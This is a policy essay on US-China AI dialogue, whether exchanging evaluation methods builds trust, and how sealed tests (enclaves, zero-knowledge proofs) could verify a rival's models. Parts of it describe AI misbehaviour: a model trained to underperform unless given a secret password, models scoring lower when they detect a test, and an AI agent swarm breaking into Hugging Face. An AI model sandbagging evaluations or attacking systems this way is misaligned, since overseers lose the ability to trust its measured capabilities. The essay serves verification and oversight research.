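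An expert could also judge the testers' skill from how they chose the token limit, whether they read the records of failed attempts, and what they do about broken tasks. Written procedures are weaker evidence of that skill than working tasks, because any government could copy the guidance that the network's institutes now have on many of these points.

Knowing that the testers are skilled is useful, but it doesn't make their reports more honest. If they are clearly competent, a score that later proves far too low is less likely to have been an accident. A shared method can therefore make a false report easier to judge afterwards, even though it can't expose one at the time.

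Rivals can sometimes test each other's models themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. By 8 July, American testers had published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released in February. The testers knew which model they had, chose the settings and wrote the report, so they did not have to rely on Chinese claims about its abilities. They also didn't need a Chinese test method, which would mainly help in a joint run comparing the two sides' skill.

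Access through a company's own servers is less useful than a downloaded copy. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 before its developer released it for download, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on it as on other downloadable models after the release.

The United States also benefits from this route more than China does, because the leading American models in these comparisons are closed. Chinese testers would have to use the public versions with safeguards on, while UK AISI and CAISI switched those safeguards off for their own tests. The Chinese testers would therefore see less than the models' full capabilities.

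Neither government can use this route to test a model that the other has not released, and some models never reach the public. British testers could examine Mythos Preview only because Anthropic gave it to them. A government would be even less likely to release a model it had built to attack foreign networks.

Even a short delay before release would make results from a rival's public models a poor guide to what it can do today. UK AISI has estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and its tests with larger token budgets suggest faster growth. At the 4.7-month rate, a model six months ahead of the public ones could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

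Downloadable models may become a worse guide to a state's unreleased models if governments take AI testing seriously. A state that withholds its most dangerous models leaves only the safer ones for its rival to download. To learn about the withheld models, the rival would need access from their owner, or some hardware or cryptographic check that could replace that access.

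## What AI exchanges between rivals have produced so far

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks about AI since 2024, and scientists and former officials from the two countries have been meeting for longer. If these contacts had built trust, the two governments might have made new commitments or eased restrictions, but there is little sign of that yet. The talks are a poor test of whether sharing methodology builds trust, because public accounts describe a plan to exchange testing methods but no actual exchange.

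### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

Six months after the Geneva meeting, Biden and Xi both affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It's doubtful how much the meeting contributed, since an American official had already publicly invited China to make such a declaration before the two sides met in Geneva. Neither government offered the other any way to check that it was keeping its word.

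*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China led the race. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also quotes his plan to take American best practices and "roll those out to the world". That sounds more like instruction than exchange, and it suggests that the US government came to the talks because it felt strong, regardless of what it thought of China's intentions.

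The first session of the new dialogue took place in New York on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations and gave no details of the discussion, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said he hoped to begin work on protocols so that the two sides would agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state attackers. His remarks, as reported in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, did not mention testing methods. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls, which China had complained about in Geneva, out of the talks.

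The leaders confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel later that week, but their governments used different names for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue". Both statements promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another session in or by November, but neither quoted passage mentioned testing.

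In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported the remark to Chinese-speaking audiences. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list testing among its subjects. So the United States had proposed an exchange of methods, and China had not publicly accepted or refused it.

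When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

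It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue session planned for November. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as set for November. A session on test methods needs people who run tests, so a conversation between presidents about guardrails would not replace it.

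### An alert line without a definition of an alert

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks so far. Either government could use it to warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Neither has said publicly who would answer, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

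Earlier direct lines have a patchy record. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert system was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but that the question was whether the two sides would use it well.

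Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the channel can work without strategic trust because both countries are vulnerable. This is plausible for accidents neither side wants. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such a swarm reached Chinese systems, the US government would have strong reason to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

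A shared evaluation method could help here even if it did not build trust in each other's intentions. To decide whether an incident is serious, both sides need a common way to describe what a model did, how much freedom it had and whether anyone had told it to act. Test designers already need this vocabulary. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

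The channel could also produce better evidence of a rival's honesty than a description of its tests would, because the other side can sometimes check an incident report against what it saw on its own networks. Suppose American agencies detect three serious Chinese incidents. If a candid government reports each incident with probability 0.9 and a secretive one with probability 0.3, reports of all three would multiply the odds that China is candid by 27. But a secretive government that guessed which incidents the Americans had detected would report exactly those. Its reports would then be nearly worthless as evidence about incidents that only China could see.

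### Scientists who agree on the dangers

Unofficial contacts have gone into more technical detail. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China, the United States and other countries to write joint statements. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they urged states to support research on ways to check safety claims made by developers and by other states. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for more coordination between national safety authorities, and they issued a further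 statement in London in 2026.

These statements are good evidence that experts on both sides can agree on which dangers to test for, but they reveal much less about the governments. The scientists don't control either country's unreleased models, and people who distrust the other country's researchers are unlikely to take part. The participants also don't seem to think their good relations are enough, since they asked for verification in the Venice statement.

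The Singapore Consensus, whose first edition appeared in May 2025, came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and Chinese and American researchers helped write it. It sets out research priorities in three areas, the first of which is assessing risk, including better ways to measure dangerous abilities. It argues that competitors can gain from cooperating on some safety research, as rival aircraft makers gain from sharing safety information. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a government may want its rival's networks to be easy to attack, while an aircraft maker rarely wants its competitor's planes to crash.

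Former officials and academics have also held track II talks. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, has described seven years of them. One series, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, began in 2019, and its participants published a joint glossary of AI terms in 2024. Agreeing on terms is a sensible step before agreeing on tests, and it took the group about five years, though the pandemic interrupted travel for much of that time. Governments with more staff and a deadline could move faster, but official definitions could be harder to settle because, unlike a glossary, they commit governments to something.

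### Finding the Chinese counterpart

An exchange of test methods needs organisations on both sides that run tests. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and these members do most of the technical work.

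This structure helps informal exchange, because American researchers already know many of the people involved. It helps less in building trust in the Chinese government's reports, because a laboratory scientist can explain a test in detail but have no authority over whether the state runs it on a secret model or what the state then tells Washington.

Some Chinese methodology is already public. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The laboratory then published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and help with biological weapons. American officials could read the methods and results without negotiating anything. An official exchange would have to add something they can't get from a paper, such as answers to questions or a demonstration with a working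 test.

### The network that China has not joined

Government testers exchange methods in detail, but mostly between friendly states. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. China is not a member of the network, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

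The network's joint exercises show that test designers learn a lot by comparing their work, but they can't show that this creates trust between rivals. Most of these governments were already close partners that had shared far more sensitive intelligence for decades. The order of events suggests that trust led to the exchange, and that trust is one reason the governments could swap records of test runs as well as descriptions of tests.

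Canada's institute has argued for being open about methods while withholding hazardous material, a policy that is easier to apply to a rival. If testers publish how they chose the tasks, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored them, outsiders can find mistakes and run comparable tests, though they can't repeat the original exactly.

Publishing evaluation methods carries less political risk than sharing them privately with China. If a Chinese model later improved suddenly, critics would find it hard to blame officials, as theyblamed laboratory visits in 1999, because everyone could have read the same document. But publication is an even weaker signal to a particular rival than a private exchange, because a government that publishes its methods for its own researchers and allies has done nothing special for China.

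### Talks and restrictions in the same autumn

The United States mostly tightened its restrictions after the talks. If the talks had raised the two governments' trust in each other's intentions, one might have expected them to relax some restrictions instead.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying American models | Accusation |
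| 20 September | Bessent and He hold the first session of the AI dialogue | Talks |
| 26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel | Talks |
| 27 October | A US notice reports an order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Restriction |
| 10 November | Bessent says he expects to exchange testing practices | Talks |
| Just before 19 November | The United States tightens limits on exports of AI chips to China | Restriction |
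| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss guardrails in Shenzhen | Talks |
| By 24 November | The United States blacklists Megaspeed and other South-East Asian firms | Restriction |

The accusation of 8 September concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies, among them the National Security Agency, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba and alleged "malicious campaigns" that the Chinese government probably knew about. China called this "groundless". The charge bears directly on trust in intentions, because the agencies are accusing Beijing of tolerating the theft of American technology. It also makes exchanging elicitation techniques harder to defend in Washington, since they help people get more out of a model.

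The removal of DeepSeek is weaker evidence. The order cited supply chain and data security risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). An American official could trust a Chinese tester's full report on a model's hacking ability and still not want the model to handle government data. Governments often keep a rival's products off their computers for reasons that better test methods would not address.

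The United States eased its limits on chip exports somewhat in 2026, but it did so before the talks. In January the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, but according to Stan, the licensed chips were still not shipping in September. A week before the Shenzhen summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) argued that American calls for AI cooperation contradicted American limits on technology exports.

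American companies, meanwhile, kept offering Chinese models. Microsoft had made DeepSeek's R1 available, and Amazon's cloud service added Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 in October. Customers can try a model before they rely on it, so they don't need to trust what a Chinese company or ministry says about its abilities.

### What polls measure

Opinion polls are another possible measure of trust, but their usual questions are too general to show whether AI talks had an effect. The Pew Research Center found that 77% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in 2025, down from 81% a year earlier. The share who called China an enemy fell from 42% to 33%. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that support for friendly cooperation with China rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

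American attitudes therefore improved while the official AI talks were suspended. The Geneva meeting fell between the two Pew polls, but it was closed and produced no agreement, so it can have changed few respondents' minds. A further improvement in a 2027 poll would be weak evidence that the new dialogue had helped, because attitudes were already improving.

Surveys about AI itself measure confidence in the technology, not whether Chinese officials believe American reports. In an Ipsos poll cited in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of people in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% in the United States. To measure trust between the two sides, researchers could ask the testers and analysts who take part in an exchange how likely they think it is that a particular report from the other side is true. They could ask before and after the exchange, and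 compare the answers with those of colleagues who did not take part.

Specialists' comments to journalists don't strongly favour either view. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, called the September meeting a success because the two sides promised to keep talking, but said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". MacCarthy and Schonander expect the reverse, that technical substance will produce the trust. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University set a lower standard in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), saying the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. By that standard the autumn's meetings succeeded, even though Trump rejected global AI regulation during the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global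 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Better relations as the cause

The AI dialogue grew out of a broader improvement in relations. It began inside the trade consultations, a few days before a state visit at which the two governments also extended a trade truce and agreed to improve communication between their militaries. Fear probably helped too, since the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in the summer had made calls for safety testing more urgent. Any goodwill that followed the talks might therefore come from lower tariffs, repeated meetings between the presidents or shared fear.

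Historians of nuclear testing face the same difficulty with Gorbachev, but they can at least compare governments and decades. The AI exchanges involve only one pair of rivals, and there is no similar pair without talks to compare them with. The first session in New York was also less than eleven weeks before the beginning of December, which is too little time for an exploitative government to reveal itself or for a trustworthy one to build a reputation.

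The thaw should have helped every subject on the two leaders' agenda, so a rough comparison between subjects may show what the AI talks have lacked. On fentanyl, China added export controls on two more of the chemicals that traffickers use to make the drug, and both governments pointed to recent arrests, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). American officials can look for those chemicals in seized shipments and count arrests. On AI, the same summit produced a promise to talk and a channel with no published rules. The AI dialogue is much younger than cooperation on drugs, so it may need more time. But the drug measures gave each government something to observe, and exchanging test methods would not let either government observe models it cannot access.

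## Ways to turn a shared method into a result the rival can check

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to build ways of checking AI models now, while trust is scarce. Dong writes that "the order is wrong" when states try to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards, though Dong grants that this sounds logical. Dong's model is Cold War arms control, which relied on seismic stations, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to count on the other's good intentions.

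The Cold War record supports part of this, although the Americans could set up their stations in Kazakhstan only after Gorbachev consented. A state can check a rival before trusting it, but only if the rival's government is willing to be checked.

Dong also explains why neither government would accept the other's tests as they stand. To Beijing, an evaluation system built around closed American models looks like a tool of the companies that own them, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong therefore wants the two sides to design the checks jointly, which they can do only if they exchange methods. On this view, the exchange is useful as part of a checking system even if it doesn't build trust.

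### A sealed test, step by step

Suppose the Chinese government says that an unreleased model gets no further than step 10 of The Last Ones, and American officials want to check. China won't hand over the model, and the United States won't hand over the working simulation. The two sides could proceed as follows:

1. The Chinese developer gives the Americans a fingerprint of the model. This is a short string computed from the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights.
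2. Both sides agree on the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, the scoring and the one result that will come out, such as whether any attempt passed step 10.
3. They start a computer with an enclave, a sealed part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each side checks what software the enclave is running.
4. China sends in the encrypted model and the United States sends in the encrypted tasks. The enclave confirms that the model matches the fingerprint and runs the test.
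5. The enclave releases the agreed result with a signed record of which model, test and software produced it, and then erases everything else.

The third step is the hardest to trust. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a key and sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. If most of that software is public, each side can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. The signature is worthless if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer vouches for a fake chip.

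Both sides may also want to hide some of their code. A developer may not want to show how its model runs, but the testers need to know that the hidden code won't leak their tasks. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data outside the enclave.

A zero-knowledge proof serves the same purpose without a sealed chip. It certifies mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer runs the model and produces the proof, and the rival checks the proof, each on its own computers. However, the developer sees the tasks, which an enclave can keep hidden, and can train later models on them.

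The enclave would therefore let the two governments share a description of the test, keep the tasks secret and release one narrow result, whereas the original proposal was to share the tests and withhold the scores. RAND's worry that a rival would train on the tasks would matter much less. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would also matter much less, because the inspectors would learn only what the two sides had agreed to release.

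### What the prototypes have run

Early zero-knowledge proofs worked only for tiny models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a general tool for proving test results on models with secret weights. The largest language model in the paper had 250,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while leading models have many billions. Each token took 46 minutes to prove, though less than three seconds to check. A 1,000-token answer would have taken about a month to prove, unless many computers shared the work.

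Newer systems handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, took about six and a half minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 7 billion parameters. More recent systems can prove a whole generated answer at once, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

Another way to save time is to prove only a sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces. The developer commits to the values at the boundaries between pieces before a random draw selects which pieces it must prove. Proving five pieces took 21 minutes on a computer with two terabytes of memory. Checking the proofs took 46 seconds and didn't require access to the weights.

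Such a sample is more likely to expose a big lie than a small one. A developer that secretly ran a different model would make almost every piece false and would almost certainly be caught. But if only one piece in the middle was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or about 2%. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of finding it. Someone other than the developer also has to control the random draw, because the developer could keep redrawing until the sample missed the false piece. Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs hide the weights, and a rival state would insist on keeping its weights hidden.

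Enclaves can run large models much faster, but the two sides have to trust whoever makes the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave had no graphics chip, so the model had to be compressed, and it processed only 1.84 tokens a second. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on an ordinary graphics chip. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so a rival that saw only the enclave's result would have underestimated the full model.

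At that speed, one attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens would take about 21 months and cost $5,800. On an ordinary graphics chip, it would take about six days and cost $120.

The most important advance of 2026 was a test that kept both the model and the questions secret. Trask and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 pilot by Britain's institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

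Speed is no longer the main obstacle for enclaves. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Prototype | Model | Running cost | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | The mathematics and how it was set up |
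| Sampled proof, 2026 | 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 pieces | The same, plus an outside random draw |
| Enclave without a graphics chip, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 48 times the usual price per token | Amazon |
| Enclave with a graphics chip, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5% extra | That the cloud company and chipmakers won't collude |

That last assumption is reasonable between companies but much harder to make between rival states. In the Gemini test, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the outside testers had to trust that Google and the chipmakers would not work together against them. If an American company made the chips for a test of a Chinese model, Beijing could suspect that Washington had asked for a backdoor. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers'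 hardware, so that each side can choose which signature to believe. But every extra enclave holds a copy of the model and the tasks, and one faulty enclave is enough to leak them.

Whoever holds the machine also has an advantage. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chipmakers have moved towards enclaves that run fast but resist physical attacks less well. Cloud customers can accept this weakness if they trust the company that guards the building, but a government testing its rival's model in the rival's data centre could not.

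*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that enclaves on graphics chips could not yet cover several chips working together, so they were better suited to small checks than to the largest models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google does not run Gemini in enclaves for its ordinary customers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents any such service.

None of these prototypes ran anything like a cyberattack exercise. They mostly gave models fixed inputs and recorded the outputs. A sealed version of The Last Ones would have to hold the whole simulated network and let the model use hacking tools on that network without giving the model a way out.

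### What is ready and what needs years of work

Two large studies from July 2025 considered how states could verify agreements on AI, and neither found a technical system ready to use against a determined rival.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, including enclaves. Two use separate devices: one would record the data passing between chips, and the other would record physical signs such as power use. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. These three need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

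Experience supports their doubts about chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technology. Engineers often can't repair such a flaw once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

One proposal is to build a small computer cluster just for checking, which would reduce how much each side has to trust the other's chips. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, so it would know that the test results weren't faked. To make sure nobody carried the model away, the inspected side would control the outer room and everything that left it. The two sides would still have to agree on a place and on procedures for guards who don't trust each other.

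In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a similar plan for a neutral data centre that both sides would build and monitor. Developers' ordinary data centres would send it fingerprints of their models and computations. A developer could later bring a model to the neutral centre, show that it matched an earlier fingerprint and have it tested there. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a sturdier system would take one to three years of intense effort. They say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build a secure enough neutral centre.

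These estimates depend on governments deciding to do the work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, still wrote that the tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets, so the claim was about what governments might build.

### A yes or no about a warhead

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Detailed measurements of a warhead's radiation can reveal its design, but if the host keeps the measurements secret, the inspector can't tell whether the result is genuine. Engineers developed the information barrier in response, a sealed instrument that measures the object, compares the readings with agreed limits and shows only a green or a red light.

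The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to find a way for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its shape or exact composition. Their experts decided to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. They developed prototype equipment and a model legal agreement. Both governments had lost interest by the time the initiative ended in 2002, and neither ever placed any weapons plutonium under inspection through it.

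Six years of official work on a shared method produced much of what inspectors would have needed, but no inspections followed. Work on a sealed AI test could also end without the test ever being used.

The equipment is an encouraging precedent because it showed that rivals can agree on a narrow question and build a device to answer it. But an AI model may perform worse when it detects a test, whereas plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not it is being inspected. A green light also showed only what was in one container, not whether the plutonium had come from a real warhead or how many warheads the country still had.

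### Why both sides have to understand the test

A certificate might state that the model with one fingerprint passed the test with another fingerprint. If the Americans don't know which test the second fingerprint identifies, the model may have passed something as irrelevant as a spelling test. South and colleagues make this point about private benchmarks, whose results they call "information-free in a vacuum".

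The inspected side needs to understand the test too. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector who secretly tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could reveal a weakness in the inspected side's forces, even though the test was supposed to be about safety. Limiting each test to a yes-or-no result helps, but a long series of tests can still reveal a lot, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities.

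The inspected side has to know what a test is for and how it works, but it can't see the tasks, because it could then train the model to fail them. Harack and colleagues suggest that experts from neutral countries could examine the secret tasks, or that researchers could develop public tests that check whether a private test does what its owner says. The inspected side could still refuse a test, but refusing one that looked plainly harmless would give the other side reason to be suspicious.

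In Trask and colleagues' procedure, each side can give the other a dummy version of its model or test before the real run, so that both can write compatible code. A dummy cyber test could use the same format as the real one on a harmless network. Two governments could exchange these dummies long before they agreed to test anything secret.

The two sides would also have to agree on who or what does the elicitation inside the sealed machine. Baker and colleagues describe three options. Fixed software reveals the least, but it can't react when a model does something unexpected. Human testers can react, but they have to see some of what the model does. AI agents could adapt like humans and have their memory wiped afterwards, but each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. A government that had never discussed elicitation with its rival would struggle to choose among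 these options or judge whether the rival's choice was a trick.

### The model outside the sealed machine

A sealed test can show that the tested model is the declared one and that nobody changed the result. These are two of the four conditions for an informative score. The test may still be badly designed, and the model may still be performing below its ability.

Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could train a model to perform poorly unless the user enters a secret password. An enclave would then accurately report a low score for the right model. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled testers with full access would always discover the trick.

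The larger problem is that a state may have other models. A fingerprint identifies one set of weights, but nothing built so far can show that those are the strongest weights the state has. China could submit last year's model and pass every test honestly while keeping its best one secret.

Baker and colleagues would check for hidden models by accounting for computing power. Inspectors would first check that known data centres did only the work their owners declared, perhaps by comparing that work with the power they used. They would then look for secret data centres, for instance by tracking AI chips from the factory. If inspectors accounted for every large block of computing, no large model could have been trained elsewhere.

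A cheating state would choose whichever part of this system was easiest to beat. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a faked test but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would hide a data centre, and the whole system would catch it about 10% of the time. Better evaluation methods would improve only the chance of detecting a faked test.

Accounting also misses small jobs. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A state could have a general model tested and then train it further for cyberattacks, which takes far less computing. The new version would have a different fingerprint, but the rival would find out only if it could check the model again once it was in use.

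Sealed tests are therefore better suited to widely used models. A company could prove that the version it runs for customers matches the one that passed. American companies could also let Chinese testers examine their closed models with the safeguards switched off. That would reduce American testers' advantage but reveal nothing about a secret military model.

### Whether the method could wait

If a shared method becomes useful only once there is something to check, the two governments could put off the exchange until they want an agreement. Two past cases support this objection. Scientists agreed on the detection system of 1958 in one summer, and the Joint Verification Experiment took place about a year after specialists met to plan it. Waiting would also avoid years of leaks, and because AI tests go out of date quickly, any shared early might be obsolete by the time they were needed.

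But the 1958 agreement broke down within months, when new data changed what its numbers meant. Equipment also takes longer to develop than a method. Harack and colleagues point out that engineers worked on nuclear verification on a large scale for many years before the United States and the Soviet Union relied on it in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues also advise assuming that any hardware or software has weaknesses unless experts have examined it intensively for years. Two governments that began in the middle of a crisis could probably write a test in weeks, but neither would have good reason to trust the sealed machine that ran it.

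The objection is therefore right about the parts of a method that change fastest, such as the current tasks and token limits, but weaker for the parts that the machinery depends on: the format of a test, the possible results, and the rules for inspecting hidden code. Even the work on these parts doesn't have to begin with officials. Harack and colleagues propose that governments let academics from all countries work on the technical problems together, and much of the software could be public.

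An early official exchange would be most useful if it included a trial of the testing system. The two governments could run an agreed test in an enclave on a model that anyone can download, then repeat it on their own computers. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, they would know that either the enclave or their understanding of the test was at fault. Each side could also try to cheat, by swapping the model or altering the software, to see whether the other would notice.
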